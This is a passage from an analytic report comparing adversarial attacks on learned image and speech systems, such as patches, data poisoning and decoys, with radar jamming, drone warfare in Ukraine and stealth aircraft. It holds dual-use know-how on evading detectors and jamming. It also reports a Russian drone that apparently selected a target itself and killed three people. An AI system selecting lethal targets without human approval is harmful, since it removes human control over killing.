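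The simplest kind of classifier, f(x) = sign(w·x + b), shows why such small changes can go so far. Suppose the attacker changes every number in the input by ε, each in the harmful direction. The total that decides the class moves by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If he chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would typically move by

ε · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

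When all n weights are the same size, a deliberate change moves the total √n times as far as random noise of the same strength. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers, so the factor is about 55. Random noise would need 55 times the strength, or 3,072 times the power, to move the total as far. Neural networks are more complicated than this, so the figure is only a guide. But earlier researchers had blamed networks' vulnerability to deliberate changes on both the number of inputs and their nearly linear behaviour over short distances.

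Radar jammers gained the same advantage decades earlier by copying a radar's compressed pulse instead of transmitting noise. In both cases the attacker succeeds by matching what the receiver adds up. The power equation mainly describes noise jamming. Flares had no burn-through range against early heat-seeking missiles, which followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. The lack of a burn-through range therefore comes from deception, not from learning.

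The factor of 55 also assumes that the attacker can set every pixel value in the image, but in the field he can change only the scene in front of the camera.

### One attack, many victims

All SA-6s of one model shared a design and therefore its faults. Adversarial examples can fool even networks that different people trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues think this happens because the fragile features are in the data, where any network may find them. To test this, they trained five types of network on the mislabelled pictures they had made with one standard network. Attacks designed for the standard network most often fooled the types that had learned most from these pictures.

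Nakkiran's bugs also support this explanation, because they carried no features and rarely transferred to another network. They made a freshly trained network choose the attacker's intended wrong class 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for an ordinary attack. Yet they worked almost perfectly on the network he had made them for. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this result strengthened the link between features and transfer.

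Separately designed radars could also share a weakness. Window, the British chaff, worked against two different German radars because they used similar wavelengths, much as an adversarial example works against networks trained on similar data. But the British could predict which radars a given strip would affect, while the owner of a network has to run the attack to find out whether the network is vulnerable.

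If attacks transfer because networks have features in common, owners may be able to reduce transfer by making their networks less alike. Li and colleagues found that attacks made on networks trained by one method hardly worked on networks trained by another. An army that used several training methods might get some of the protection Egypt had in 1973, when its missile radars used more frequency bands than any one fighter could jam. The RAND team's test on CIFAR-10 was less encouraging, but it varied the architecture and the data, not the training method.

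### Would anyone notice?

In the RAND team's scenario, software searches images for a valuable target and people review only what it finds, so no one looks at an image in which the software has missed the target. Zhang and colleagues believe an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, so an attacker who wants to use a disguise for months needs it to go unnoticed.

Noise jamming is visible on the radar screen, but deception jamming can leave the operator with an ordinary-looking track in the wrong place. Air-defence crews still usually found out that they had failed to stop an aircraft, because it went on to drop its bombs. By contrast, an analyst using software to search for parked missile launchers may never learn which ones it missed.

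The owner of a learned system can notice such a failure sooner by paying analysts to check a random sample of images. Suppose a disguised vehicle appears in 50 images a day and analysts check 2 per cent of all images. They have about a 64 per cent chance of seeing the vehicle at least once on the first day, and more than a 99 per cent chance within five days. This works only if the disguise fools software but not people. A printed pattern on a roof would probably look odd to an analyst, but good camouflage netting might fool the analyst too.

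### What a repair costs

Ilyas and colleagues' account helps explain why robust models tend to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. A network might, for example, have one clear clue that is right 90 per cent of the time and 400 faint ones that are each right 55 per cent of the time. If the faint clues are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 98 per cent of the time. An attacker who can reverse every faint clue can also reverse the vote, so robust training teaches the network to rely on the clear clue alone, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 98 to 90 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues note that this loss isn't inevitable, and describe a similar problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust rule exists but only robust training finds it.

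They also proposed a less demanding remedy, filtering the fragile features out of the training pictures and then training normally. It hasn't held up well. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the resulting network was only 2 per cent accurate under attack at the usual limit for CIFAR-10, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training.

Retraining also gives the enemy a chance to tamper with the new data. Nakkiran calculated from Ilyas and colleagues' results that an attacker who slightly altered every CIFAR-10 training picture, while leaving the labels correct, could make the trained network give a chosen wrong answer 43.7 per cent of the time. This is a worst case, because an enemy could seldom alter every picture. But an army that retrains on images of enemy territory gets some of its data from scenes the enemy arranges.

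Repairs to engineered systems, such as the Navy's fixes for single jammers and the rules missiles use to reject flares, also had side effects. But an engineer usually knows which rule has changed and what to retest. Retraining a network can change any of its weights, so new errors may appear on images unrelated to the attack.

Sometimes, however, the repair looks easy. The RAND team trained a detector to find ten types of military vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images, which are detailed pictures made by combining the echoes a moving radar collects along its path. The team then simulated putting a corner reflector on each vehicle. This metal corner sends radar energy straight back, and one only 30 cm wide can appear as large on radar as an object of 500 square metres.

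| Condition | Detector's score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57 |
| Reflector in the centre of each vehicle | 32 |
| Reflectors placed at random in the scene | 57 |
| Reflector in the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56 |

Retraining recovered nearly all of the detector's score, which measures how well it both finds and identifies vehicles. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how the retrained detector did on vehicles without reflectors, or with reflectors somewhere else. KataGo also learned to beat the attack it had trained against, but then lost to variations on it.

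### Printed patches over the desert

The RAND team also tested an attack outdoors. They drove a Jeep around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a professional photographer filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The patches had colourful patterns designed to stop a detector from finding the vehicle.

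The team designed the patches on the assumption that the attacker knew everything about the three detectors, and used only colours that a printer could reproduce. When the team inserted the patches digitally into the images used to train the detectors, detection rates fell almost to zero for all three.

The printed patches were much less effective. In the team's published examples from about 100 feet, detectors split the Jeep into two objects instead of missing it. Above that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve their patterns.

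A rough calculation shows why height mattered so much. If each pixel covers an angle α (in radians) and the smallest coloured area in the pattern is w metres wide, the camera begins to blur neighbouring areas together beyond about

R = w / α

If a pixel covers half a thousandth of a radian and the pattern's details are 3 cm wide, R is 60 metres. At 120 metres the pattern has blurred, but a 4-metre vehicle still spans about 67 pixels, which may be plenty for a detector. The patch therefore fails when the camera is far away, unlike noise jamming, which fails when the radar gets close. The attacker can enlarge the pattern, but only up to the size of the vehicle.

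Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from a surveillance aircraft about 250 km away would take a patch at least as large as a football field. The size needed also depends on the lens, because a lens that magnifies the vehicle magnifies the pattern too. They therefore recommend detectors that can recognise targets at the smallest possible scale, or several detectors that each examine the image at a different size.

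They add that even if a patch worked 99 per cent of the time, a detector running at 30 frames a second would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, enough to follow it. This assumes that each frame is an independent trial, which is doubtful because neighbouring frames show the vehicle from almost the same angle and distance. A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the vehicle might stay hidden for a minute and then be detectable for another.

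Zhang and colleagues conclude from these tests that attacks meant to hide objects threaten the American military less than academic research implies. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect that researchers had picked their best examples. Their evidence has weaknesses, however. They give no detection rates for the flights, none of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. The flights took place no later than 2022 and used only one detector design and one method of making patches.

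Alhajjar sees the danger differently. He argues that armed forces want to send robots into enemy-held areas that are too risky for soldiers, where the enemy has the time and control to prepare an attack. He cites strips of tape that made self-driving vehicles swerve into the wrong lane or speed through a stop sign. He ran no tests of his own, but he and the RAND team are partly discussing different situations. A vehicle on the road has to approach the sign closely and roughly head-on, while a surveillance aircraft can choose its height and angle. The RAND team also left out decoys and attacks that make a system mistake one object for another, such as a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, which is among Alhajjar's main worries.

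The distinction between features and bugs may also matter here. Crawford and colleagues took images altered by attacks designed to exploit bugs and applied the flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes that developers commonly use in training. About 86 per cent of the images returned to their correct class, whereas ordinary attacks still worked about 95 per cent of the time after the same changes. A moving camera makes comparable changes, so the smallest and strangest attacks are probably the least useful in the field.

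### Static, somersaults and a cardboard box

An enemy may not need mathematics to fool a learned system. The RAND team compared a sophisticated attack on recorded speech with three crude ones, testing them against software that identifies speakers of Mandarin Chinese. The sophisticated attack adds sound that people can't hear, and in another demonstration it made a transcription program render "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward".

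| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Quieter | 75% |
| Sophisticated attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by just 10 per cent, which people couldn't hear, did serious harm. The comparison with the sophisticated attack is a little unfair, because that attack was meant for transcription software, not speaker identification. When the team sent recordings over a real radio link, the ordinary ones also arrived too noisy to transcribe. The crude methods' drawback was that they left clear statistical traces in the recordings, which made them much easier to detect than the sophisticated attack.

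The best-known military example comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* repeats it. DARPA was developing a system to warn infantry squads of approaching people. Eight US marines walked around in front of it for six days to supply training data, then tried to reach it undetected on the seventh. According to Business Insider, the system was a robot placed in the middle of a traffic circle.

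All eight people avoided detection. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up behind branches from a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and none of these five looked like a person walking.

Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre the story. The press accounts don't give the date of the test or how often the system detected people who walked normally, and Scharre warned that the test didn't show what AI could do in 2023. It is still a useful example because the marines had no access to the model's weights, but knew what it had been trained on and moved in ways the training didn't cover.

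American pilots had used much the same method in 1965, when they flew too low for North Vietnam's missile radar to track them. Both groups operated outside the conditions that a sensor could handle. Engineers could calculate or measure the minimum height at which the radar worked, but nobody could have predicted from the detector's design that it would miss a somersault.

### Kind, degree or laboratory conditions?

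That example points to the one difference that seems to be of kind rather than degree. A learned system has no list of human-written rules to consult, as an engineered system does, whether the enemy uses a printed pattern or a box. Other differences look smaller when adversarial examples are compared with deception jamming and flares, which resemble them more closely than noise jamming does. The tiny, invisible changes that made adversarial examples famous depend mostly on the attacker being able to edit the image directly.

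| Proposed difference | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can name the fault | Of kind | Engineers can work out the enemy's next move from a known rule; developers of networks have to search for it |
| No law limits the attack | Mostly laboratory conditions | Flares had no burn-through range either, and a camera blurs patterns that are too fine |
| One attack fools many systems | Of degree | Shared data has the effect that a shared wavelength had, but is harder to predict from |
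| The victim doesn't notice | Of degree | Deception jamming hides too, and random checks shorten the delay |
| Repair causes new errors | Of degree | Hand-written fixes did the same, though usually in places that engineers knew to test |

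## What does the war in Ukraine show about cycles that include learned systems?

The attacks on learned systems described so far mostly took place in laboratories or on test ranges. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the first large war in which such systems have had to work against a determined enemy. Both armies jammed each other's drones, and both then gave some drones software that can finish an attack after jamming cuts off the pilot. Evidence from the war is weaker than evidence from the laboratory, because most published figures come from manufacturers, officials and soldiers, and both sides hide what works.

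### From radio links to cables and cameras

The main weapon in this cycle is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that hobbyists built for racing. The pilot steers it by live video and, in the military version, flies an explosive into the target. Early in the war, both the pilot's commands and the video travelled by radio.

Radar jamming fails at short range, but jamming a drone's control link works best there. As the drone nears its target, the pilot's signal weakens and the signal from a jammer beside the target grows stronger. Both signals travel one way and weaken with the square of distance, so they are equally strong at the drone when its distance from the jammer is

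Dj = Dp · √( (Pj · Br) / (Pp · Bj) )

where Dp is its distance from the pilot, Pj and Pp are the powers that the jammer and the pilot radiate towards it, Br is the bandwidth of the link and Bj the bandwidth over which the jammer spreads its power. Suppose the two transmitters are equally powerful, the pilot is 10 km away and the jammer covers 1,000 times the link's bandwidth. The signals are then equal at about 316 metres.

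*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the American research institute CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres. Larger ones, with their own generators, cover much wider areas. The Christian Science Monitor reported that by November 2024, jammers that had once protected only the most valuable equipment were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles.

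Drone makers responded by changing frequencies. In the example above, a link that can hop over a band ten times as wide forces the jammer to spread its power over more frequencies, which shrinks the radius to 100 metres. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian control radios, adapted from hobby equipment, that warn the pilot of jamming and switch channels automatically. Their hopping pattern is predictable enough that an enemy could in theory imitate it, but Russian units seem much better at broad noise jamming than at deception.

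The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s. The drone couldn't change frequency, and it struggled against Russian jamming in 2022. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine over the next two years while they developed a replacement.

By mid-2024 Russia was also using drones that unwind a spool of optical fibre as they fly. The fibre carries the video and the commands, so there is no radio link to jam. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) points out that wire-guided weapons are decades old and that these drones succeeded because they were simple enough to build in large numbers. Ukraine was still racing to match Russian production in June 2025. By September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth,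 according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026).

Machine vision, software that follows a target in the camera's picture, reached the front before fibre did. Russia introduced it on the Lancet-3 attack drone in the second half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024. Both armies then had trouble making it work and turned to fibre, an older technology that spread faster because it solved the same problem more reliably.

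### How the camera takes over

A typical attack with machine vision runs as follows:

1. The pilot flies the drone by video until the target comes into view.
2. The pilot marks the target and flips a switch. The computer stores the target's outline, colour and texture.
3. In each new frame, the software finds the area that best matches what it has stored, and steers to keep that area in the centre.
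4. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim. If it doesn't, the drone carries on alone.

This removes both the jamming and the delay in the video and commands. CSIS puts that delay at two to three seconds, during which a truck at 50 km/h travels 28 to 42 metres.

In this arrangement, a person chooses the target and the software only tracks it. The software can follow a marked patch of the image without a learned system, though some products use one for part of the task. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, for example, uses one algorithm to track the target, another to fly the drone, and a neural network to keep redrawing the target's outline.

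Other products contain a model that recognises targets by itself. ZIR, another Ukrainian company, trained its software on publicly available data to recognise soldiers, cars, trucks, artillery and tanks, and says the software can lock on to a target from 1 km away. An enemy could collect much the same data, train a substitute model, and use it to prepare attacks on ZIR's software.

Some drones may already choose their own targets. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist described Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six and reportedly selected targets without an operator's approval. In July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had picked the target itself, but doesn't identify the analysts. Experts quoted in UNN's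 *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) still think the technology can't fully replace an operator.

The pilot's link must last until the drone is close enough to lock on, so jamming gained a new use in cutting the link before then. In the summer of 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the targets, so drones lost contact soon after launch. One Ukrainian guidance system, VGI-9, has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed area and the pilot can see again. A co-owner of the manufacturer PG Robotics told Channel 24's *Останні 500 метрів війни* that pilots need a better link just to see a target with better jamming.

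Camera quality is the other limit. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian developer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres. By a rough calculation, if a camera spreads 640 pixels across a 120-degree view, each pixel covers about 1.6 metres at that distance, so a 7-metre truck is only four pixels long. A lens with a 30-degree view would give the truck 17 pixels but show the pilot much less of the surroundings.

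### What jamming cost and what cameras recovered

The best-documented loss to jamming is that of Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers by satellite signals and has no learned parts. The satellites are about 20,000 km away, so a jammer that radiates as strongly from 20 km away reaches the shell with a million times the power.

In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the US Congress that Excalibur's effectiveness in Ukraine had fallen from 70 per cent to 6 per cent. He drew on work by the researcher Jack Watling. Accounts of Patt's testimony differ on how long the fall took. Defense One (2024) quotes him as saying "a matter of a few months", while a blog post, Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), reproduces an article quoting a written statement that gives six weeks.

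A confidential Ukrainian military study, which is closer to the events, covered nearly 3,000 shells and, according to Kyiv Post, found that the hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August. The number of shells fired per hit therefore rose from about 2 to about 17. The August figure is uncertain because the data for the later months were incomplete, but it matches Patt's. The six-week figure may describe the steepest part of the fall, or it may be wrong.

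Ukraine responded by no longer using the shell. The Japan Times (2024), reprinting The New York Times, reports the same pattern for the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb, a rocket-launched glide bomb that did well at first but lost accuracy as Russian forces adapted. This bomb also carried an inertial navigation system, which estimates position from the weapon's own movements, but that evidently didn't make up for the loss of satellite signals. Leaked American documents discussed in RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* suggest that jamming may also have affected American satellite-guided bombs dropped from aircraft.

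For drones, the published hit rates come from people with different interests:

| Who supplied the figure | Without machine vision | With machine vision |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a forecast |
| Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS | 10–15% for most; 30–50% for the highly skilled | Not given |
| CSIS's summary of its interviews with the military and makers | 10–20% | 70–80% |
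| Developers, March 2025 | Not given | 80% |

The evidence for the range of 70 to 80 per cent is weaker than it looks, because the official's figure was a prediction and the other figures come at least partly from companies selling the equipment. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) reports both the developers' claim and the mixed results of a National Guard drone commander who had tested the technology. Another developer, who had worked on machine vision for almost two years, called it "raw" in May 2025 and said it performed only moderately on front-line drones. His criticism deserves extra weight because he had a commercial reason to praise the technology.

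More recent evidence favours the makers. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reported in September 2026 that Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes defence technology, had tested modules from seven companies against moving ground targets. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on from more than 500 metres and hit the target without further help from the pilot. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting at least twice in three attempts. If each attempt had only a 50 per cent chance of hitting, six or more companies would pass in about one in 16 such trials. At 75 per cent, about six would be expected to pass. The result therefore fits the makers' figures, at least on a test range, but the published conditions don't mention jamming, decoys or camouflage.

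Hit rates also explain why soldiers disagreed about buying these drones. A soldier quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Ukraine’s AI Drones Aren’t a Breakthrough Yet* said he would rather have three standard drones than one with AI. If a standard drone hits 40 per cent of the time, three average 1.2 hits, compared with 0.8 for one AI drone at the makers' best figure. If jamming or a new pilot reduces the standard rate to 15 per cent, three average 0.45 hits and the AI drone is the better buy. Falling prices would also change the comparison. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module cost $50 to $100.

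Only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, or about 0.5 per cent, definitely had AI guidance. Breaking Defense reported the same count and noted that most Ukrainian drones still needed a pilot all the way to the target. No comparable share for 2026 seems to be public. Brave1 says that hits with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September, but gives no starting number. Such hits could still be few compared with the 3 million FPVs that Ukraine's forces received in 2025 alone, according to an industry association quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Как FPV-дроны создали в Украине новую оборонную отрасль*.

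### How long a lead lasts

Patt estimated that a new weapon stays at peak efficiency for about two weeks. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, concluded that both sides developed new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought a few months was typical and a few weeks possible. These are expert impressions of slightly different things, since a weapon can pass its peak long before it becomes useless.

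Cases with dates suggest a wider range:

| Change | Later response | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur hits 55% of the time, January 2023 | Russian jamming reduces this to 6%, August 2023 | 7 months |
| Skydio's X2 struggles under jamming, 2022 | Jam-resistant replacement, by 2024 | Up to 2 years |
| Russian machine vision, second half of 2023 | Ukrainian machine vision demonstrated, March 2024 | 3 to 9 months |
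| Russian fibre-optic drones, mid-2024 | Ukraine still catching up, June 2025 | A year or more |
| A new type of drone appears | Ukraine retrains its listening network to recognise the sound | About a week |

In two of these rows, one side copied the other instead of countering it. Russia moved first with both machine vision and fibre optics, which casts doubt on the claim in Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) that Russian changes consistently follow Ukrainian ones by three to six months.

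The hardware intervals are not much shorter than those over North Vietnam, where new equipment usually took several months to two years. Software made the clearest difference. The listening network, Zvook, uses microphones and a neural network to tell cruise missiles, helicopters and drones apart by their sound. When an unfamiliar drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough examples for retraining, and then updates every station remotely. Zvook is one of the few learned systems in the war with a published repair time, which falls within the RAND team's estimate of days to weeks. But a new engine is easier to handle than a deliberate disguise, because the drone makes the same sound every time.

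Other steps take longer than the software. Fitting ZIR's module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, because engineers have to adjust each design by hand. Parts can also delay production. Nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, and about 38 per cent did in 2025, according to CFR's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. Training has become quicker, and pilots can learn to use an automatic guidance system in half an hour to a day.

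Organisation matters too, though analysts disagree about which kind works best. Ukrainian soldiers, volunteers and small companies can sometimes get a prototype to the front within weeks. The Institute for the Study of War expected Russian progress to slow because the Kremlin had tightened its control over volunteer developers, including by limiting their visits to the front. But Bob Tollast, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine’s drone warriors* (2025), saw centralisation as a strength. He said Russia had made a huge effort to absorb Ukraine's lessons, and he thought its Rubikon drone unit was so well organised that Ukraine needed a central plan of its own.

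Access to data may come to determine how quickly learned systems can adapt. In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered foreign partners millions of labelled combat images for training, as Antena 3's *Războiul viitorului* (2026) reported. Britain also helped fund a Ukrainian centre meant to use front-line recordings to update drone software faster. Sharing the images more widely should speed up retraining, but it also gives Russia more places to steal them from.

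### Has anyone tried to fool the software?

Most of the reported failures of machine vision had ordinary causes. Users and developers blamed poor cameras, moving targets, hills, forests, inconsistent software and cost. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Nothing in the published account suggests that the debris was a decoy.

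Both armies use many decoys, mostly designed to fool people. Suciu, in *Война муляжей и мистификаций*, describes plywood copies of the M777 howitzer that Ukrainian crews can put together in minutes, and dummy tanks meant to make Russian troops waste Lancet drones. According to a Russian account relayed in *Российские военные показали применение ложных целей на фронте*, the model gun accounts for no more than 10 per cent of a decoy's success. The rest depends on choosing a busy area and adding vehicle tracks, rubbish, spent cartridges and an occasional campfire. Those details would persuade an analyst who watches a position for days, but they would probably have much less effect on software that looks for the shape of a gun in a single frame.

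The clearest sign of deception aimed at learned systems dates from November 2026. By then, Russian troops had begun placing uniformed mannequins along roads in occupied Ukraine, some beside pickup trucks with imitation machine guns. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* links the mannequins to Hornet-2 drones, which Russian military bloggers say can identify targets independently, and to Ukrainian attacks on supply routes since May. TSN's *Россияне начали выставлять манекены вместо военных* gives the same explanation. But both reports draw on the monitoring channel Exilenova+, and both describe the purpose only as probable. UNN adds that there is no reliable data on whether the mannequins work.

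Even if the explanation is right, a mannequin differs a lot from laboratory adversarial examples because it looks like a soldier to a person as well as to a computer. It would therefore also have been worth trying against human pilots. None of these accounts describes a confirmed case of a pattern that fooled a drone's software but would not have fooled its pilot.

There are plausible reasons for this. Until recently few drones had machine vision, and on most of those a person still chose the target, so a disguise that fooled only a recognition model would not have helped. A cheap camera at 500 metres would also blur any fine pattern. And some simpler defences work against drones whether they are flown by radio, fibre or software. For example, CEPA reports that Ukrainians built tunnels of wire and netting over roads within range of the Molniya.

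Secrecy could also hide successful attacks. Troops who found a pattern that worked would have good reason not to publish it, and Ukrainian developers would be equally reluctant to announce a weakness.

CSIS says that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their recognition models on new combat data to keep up with decoys and camouflage. It also says that AI can help see through both, but it gives no test results and no example of a particular disguise that led to a particular fix to a model. The Institute for the Study of War reviewed published footage of Russian Lancet-3 attacks and found no strikes on camouflaged targets.

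Developers can retrain a model against a disguise only after someone has noticed it. This is especially difficult when machine vision takes over because the pilot has lost contact, since the pilot may never see what the drone hit. Unless a second drone is watching, the drone's owners can't tell whether it attacked a mannequin, crashed, or destroyed a real gun crew.

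## Can one side leave the cycle, as stealth aircraft tried to?

A side leaves the cycle when it adopts a design that makes the enemy's existing countermeasures irrelevant. Fibre-optic drones, for example, have no radio link, so even a stronger jammer is useless against them. A radio that hops over more frequencies stays in the cycle, because a more powerful jammer can still beat it. The best-known attempt to leave is the stealth aircraft, whose designers tried to make its radar echo so faint that a jammer would have almost nothing to hide.

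### Shrinking the echo

Designers shrink the echo mainly through the aircraft's shape, angling its surfaces to reflect most of the radar energy away from its source. Coatings absorb part of the rest and turn it into heat. Together, the shape and coatings reduce the radar cross-section, σ.

An echo's strength is proportional to σ and falls with the fourth power of distance, so

detection range ∝ σ^(1/4)

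For an aircraft that carries its own noise jammer, the earlier formula for the ratio of jamming to echo gives

burn-through range ∝ σ^(1/2)

Suppose designers cut an aircraft's radar cross-section from 10 m² to 0.001 m², a factor of 10,000. A radar that could detect the old aircraft at 300 km would detect the new one at 30 km. The jammer's burn-through range in the report's first example would fall from 31 km to 310 metres.

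The fourth root explains why designers need such enormous reductions. Halving the cross-section shortens the detection range by only 16 per cent. But a tenfold cut in range greatly weakens an air defence. Each radar covers a hundredth of the area it did before, which opens gaps between radars. An aircraft at 900 km/h flies the last 30 km in two minutes, and an SA-2 crew in North Vietnam needed 75 seconds just to launch.

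The usual countermeasures to jamming don't help defenders much against stealth aircraft. A radar would need 10,000 times as much power to recover its old range through power alone. Changing frequency within its usual band barely strengthens the echo, and a missile that homes on jamming has no signal to follow if the aircraft transmits nothing.

Stealth also makes jamming far more effective. The small aircraft in the example could keep the old burn-through range of 31 km with a ten-thousandth of the jamming power. But the F-117, the American stealth bomber that fought in 1991 and 1999, avoided transmitting, so other aircraft had to jam for it. When the jammer stays at a fixed distance from the radar, burn-through range varies with the fourth root of the target's cross-section. With the same jamming, an aircraft with a cross-section 10,000 times smaller can therefore get ten times closer before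 the radar detects it.

### Iraq, 1991

F-117s carried out 1,788 strikes in the 1991 war against Iraq, and the Iraqis didn't hit one of them. That April, US Air Force generals showed Congress three forces that they said could achieve the same result:

| Attacking force | Bombers | Support aircraft | Purchase and 20 years of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aircraft, unguided bombs | 32 | 43 | $6.5 billion |
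| Ordinary aircraft, laser-guided bombs | 16 | 39 | $5.5 billion |
| F-117s, laser-guided bombs | 8 | 2 | $1.5 billion |

*Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, disputes this comparison. The two support aircraft were tankers, but F-117s also received jamming support at times, and fighters were positioned to protect them. The ordinary forces also shrank once Iraq's defences had weakened. Iraqi gunners sometimes opened fire before the F-117s' bombs fell, so surprise was less complete than the generals claimed. The F-117s' bombs hit 41 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 80 per cent the Pentagon had reported.

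GAO also suggests that the F-117's lack of hits may be due as much to its smaller number of strikes as to stealth. Across the aircraft it reviewed, about 0.0017 aircraft were lost or damaged per strike, and it calculated that ordinary aircraft flying 1,788 strikes would most likely have suffered no hits. This looks like a mistake, because at that rate the expected number of hits is about three and the chance of none is about 5 per cent.

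A fairer comparison is with the F-111F and F-15E, which also flew mostly at night. They took 5 hits in 4,926 strikes, and at that rate there would be about a one in six chance of flying 1,788 strikes without a hit. But the F-117 may have had the harder job. A Pentagon official quoted by The Spokesman-Review objected that the auditors had ignored the use of the most advanced weapons against the toughest defences. The F-117's record is what one would expect if stealth worked, but it can't show how much stealth contributed.

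Radar-guided missiles were also less dangerous than planners had feared. They caused only 14 of the coalition's 86 aircraft casualties, while guns and heat-seeking missiles caused 61. One reason was the attack on Iraq's radars, which helped ordinary aircraft as well as stealth aircraft. Lambeth (2002) reports in *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* that coalition aircraft fired more than 500 anti-radiation missiles in the first 24 hours, and that Iraqi radar transmissions had fallen by 95 per cent by the sixth day.

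### Serbia, 27 March 1999

On the fourth night of NATO's bombing of Serbia, a missile battery northwest of Belgrade shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft. The missile was an SA-3, a type that Air Force Materiel Command dates to 1961.

Zoltan Dani's battery used two radars. Its P-18 early-warning radar worked at low frequencies, with a wavelength of about 2 metres. According to National Security Journal, a popular defence site, this radar could detect an approaching stealth aircraft but couldn't locate it accurately enough to aim a missile. Dani then switched on the fire-control radar for about 20 seconds at a time. His crew allowed themselves 40 seconds of transmission in total before packing up and moving.

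Low frequencies help because an angled surface reflects like a mirror only if it is much larger than the wavelength. When the wavelength is about as long as a tail fin, the fin scatters energy in many directions whatever its angle. The drawback is a wide beam, because the beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At 30 km, a 2-metre wave from an 8-metre antenna spreads to about 7.5 km across, compared with 450 metres for a 3-centimetre wave from a 2-metre antenna.

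Accounts differ on how the missile found its target. Lambeth cites press reports that US Air Force investigators believed the SA-3 was not in its normal radar-guided mode, which is hard to reconcile with the story of the 20-second bursts. Another story is that the Serbs had modified their radar. The Aviationist's *25 Years Ago Today* (2024) rejects it, citing Serbian sources who say the battery's commander spread it as propaganda.

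NATO made the battery's task easier. Lambeth lists several mistakes, most of which he reports as allegations:

- **Routes.** F-117s had flown much the same way into Serbia for four nights, because NATO's commander had banned flights over Bosnia. The Aviationist puts it at three.
- **Jamming.** The supporting jammer was 130 to 160 km away and out of line with the radars it was supposed to jam.
- **Escort.** Commanders had recalled the nearby F-16s, whose anti-radiation missiles might have deterred the crew from transmitting.
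- **Surviving radars.** Three low-frequency radars still worked because earlier strikes had hit the wrong parts of their sites.

The aircraft's movements may also have made it easier to detect. Experts at Lockheed Martin, its manufacturer, said even an ordinary turn could increase the aircraft's radar cross-section a hundredfold. By the fourth-root rule, this would more than triple the range at which a radar could detect it.

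The Serbs therefore needed only a rough warning, not a new invention, because they already knew roughly where the aircraft would fly, much as North Vietnamese crews had known the B-52s' height and route. This one loss shows that an F-117 still needed jammers, escorts and varied routes, not that stealth had stopped working. The generals' 1991 chart had left out these precautions, showing two tankers as the only support.

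NATO also left the wreckage in Serbian hands. Paul Kaminski, who had managed the F-117 programme in the 1970s, worried more that an enemy would learn to build its own stealth aircraft than that the Serbs would find a way to shoot down more F-117s.

### Other ways to find a stealth aircraft

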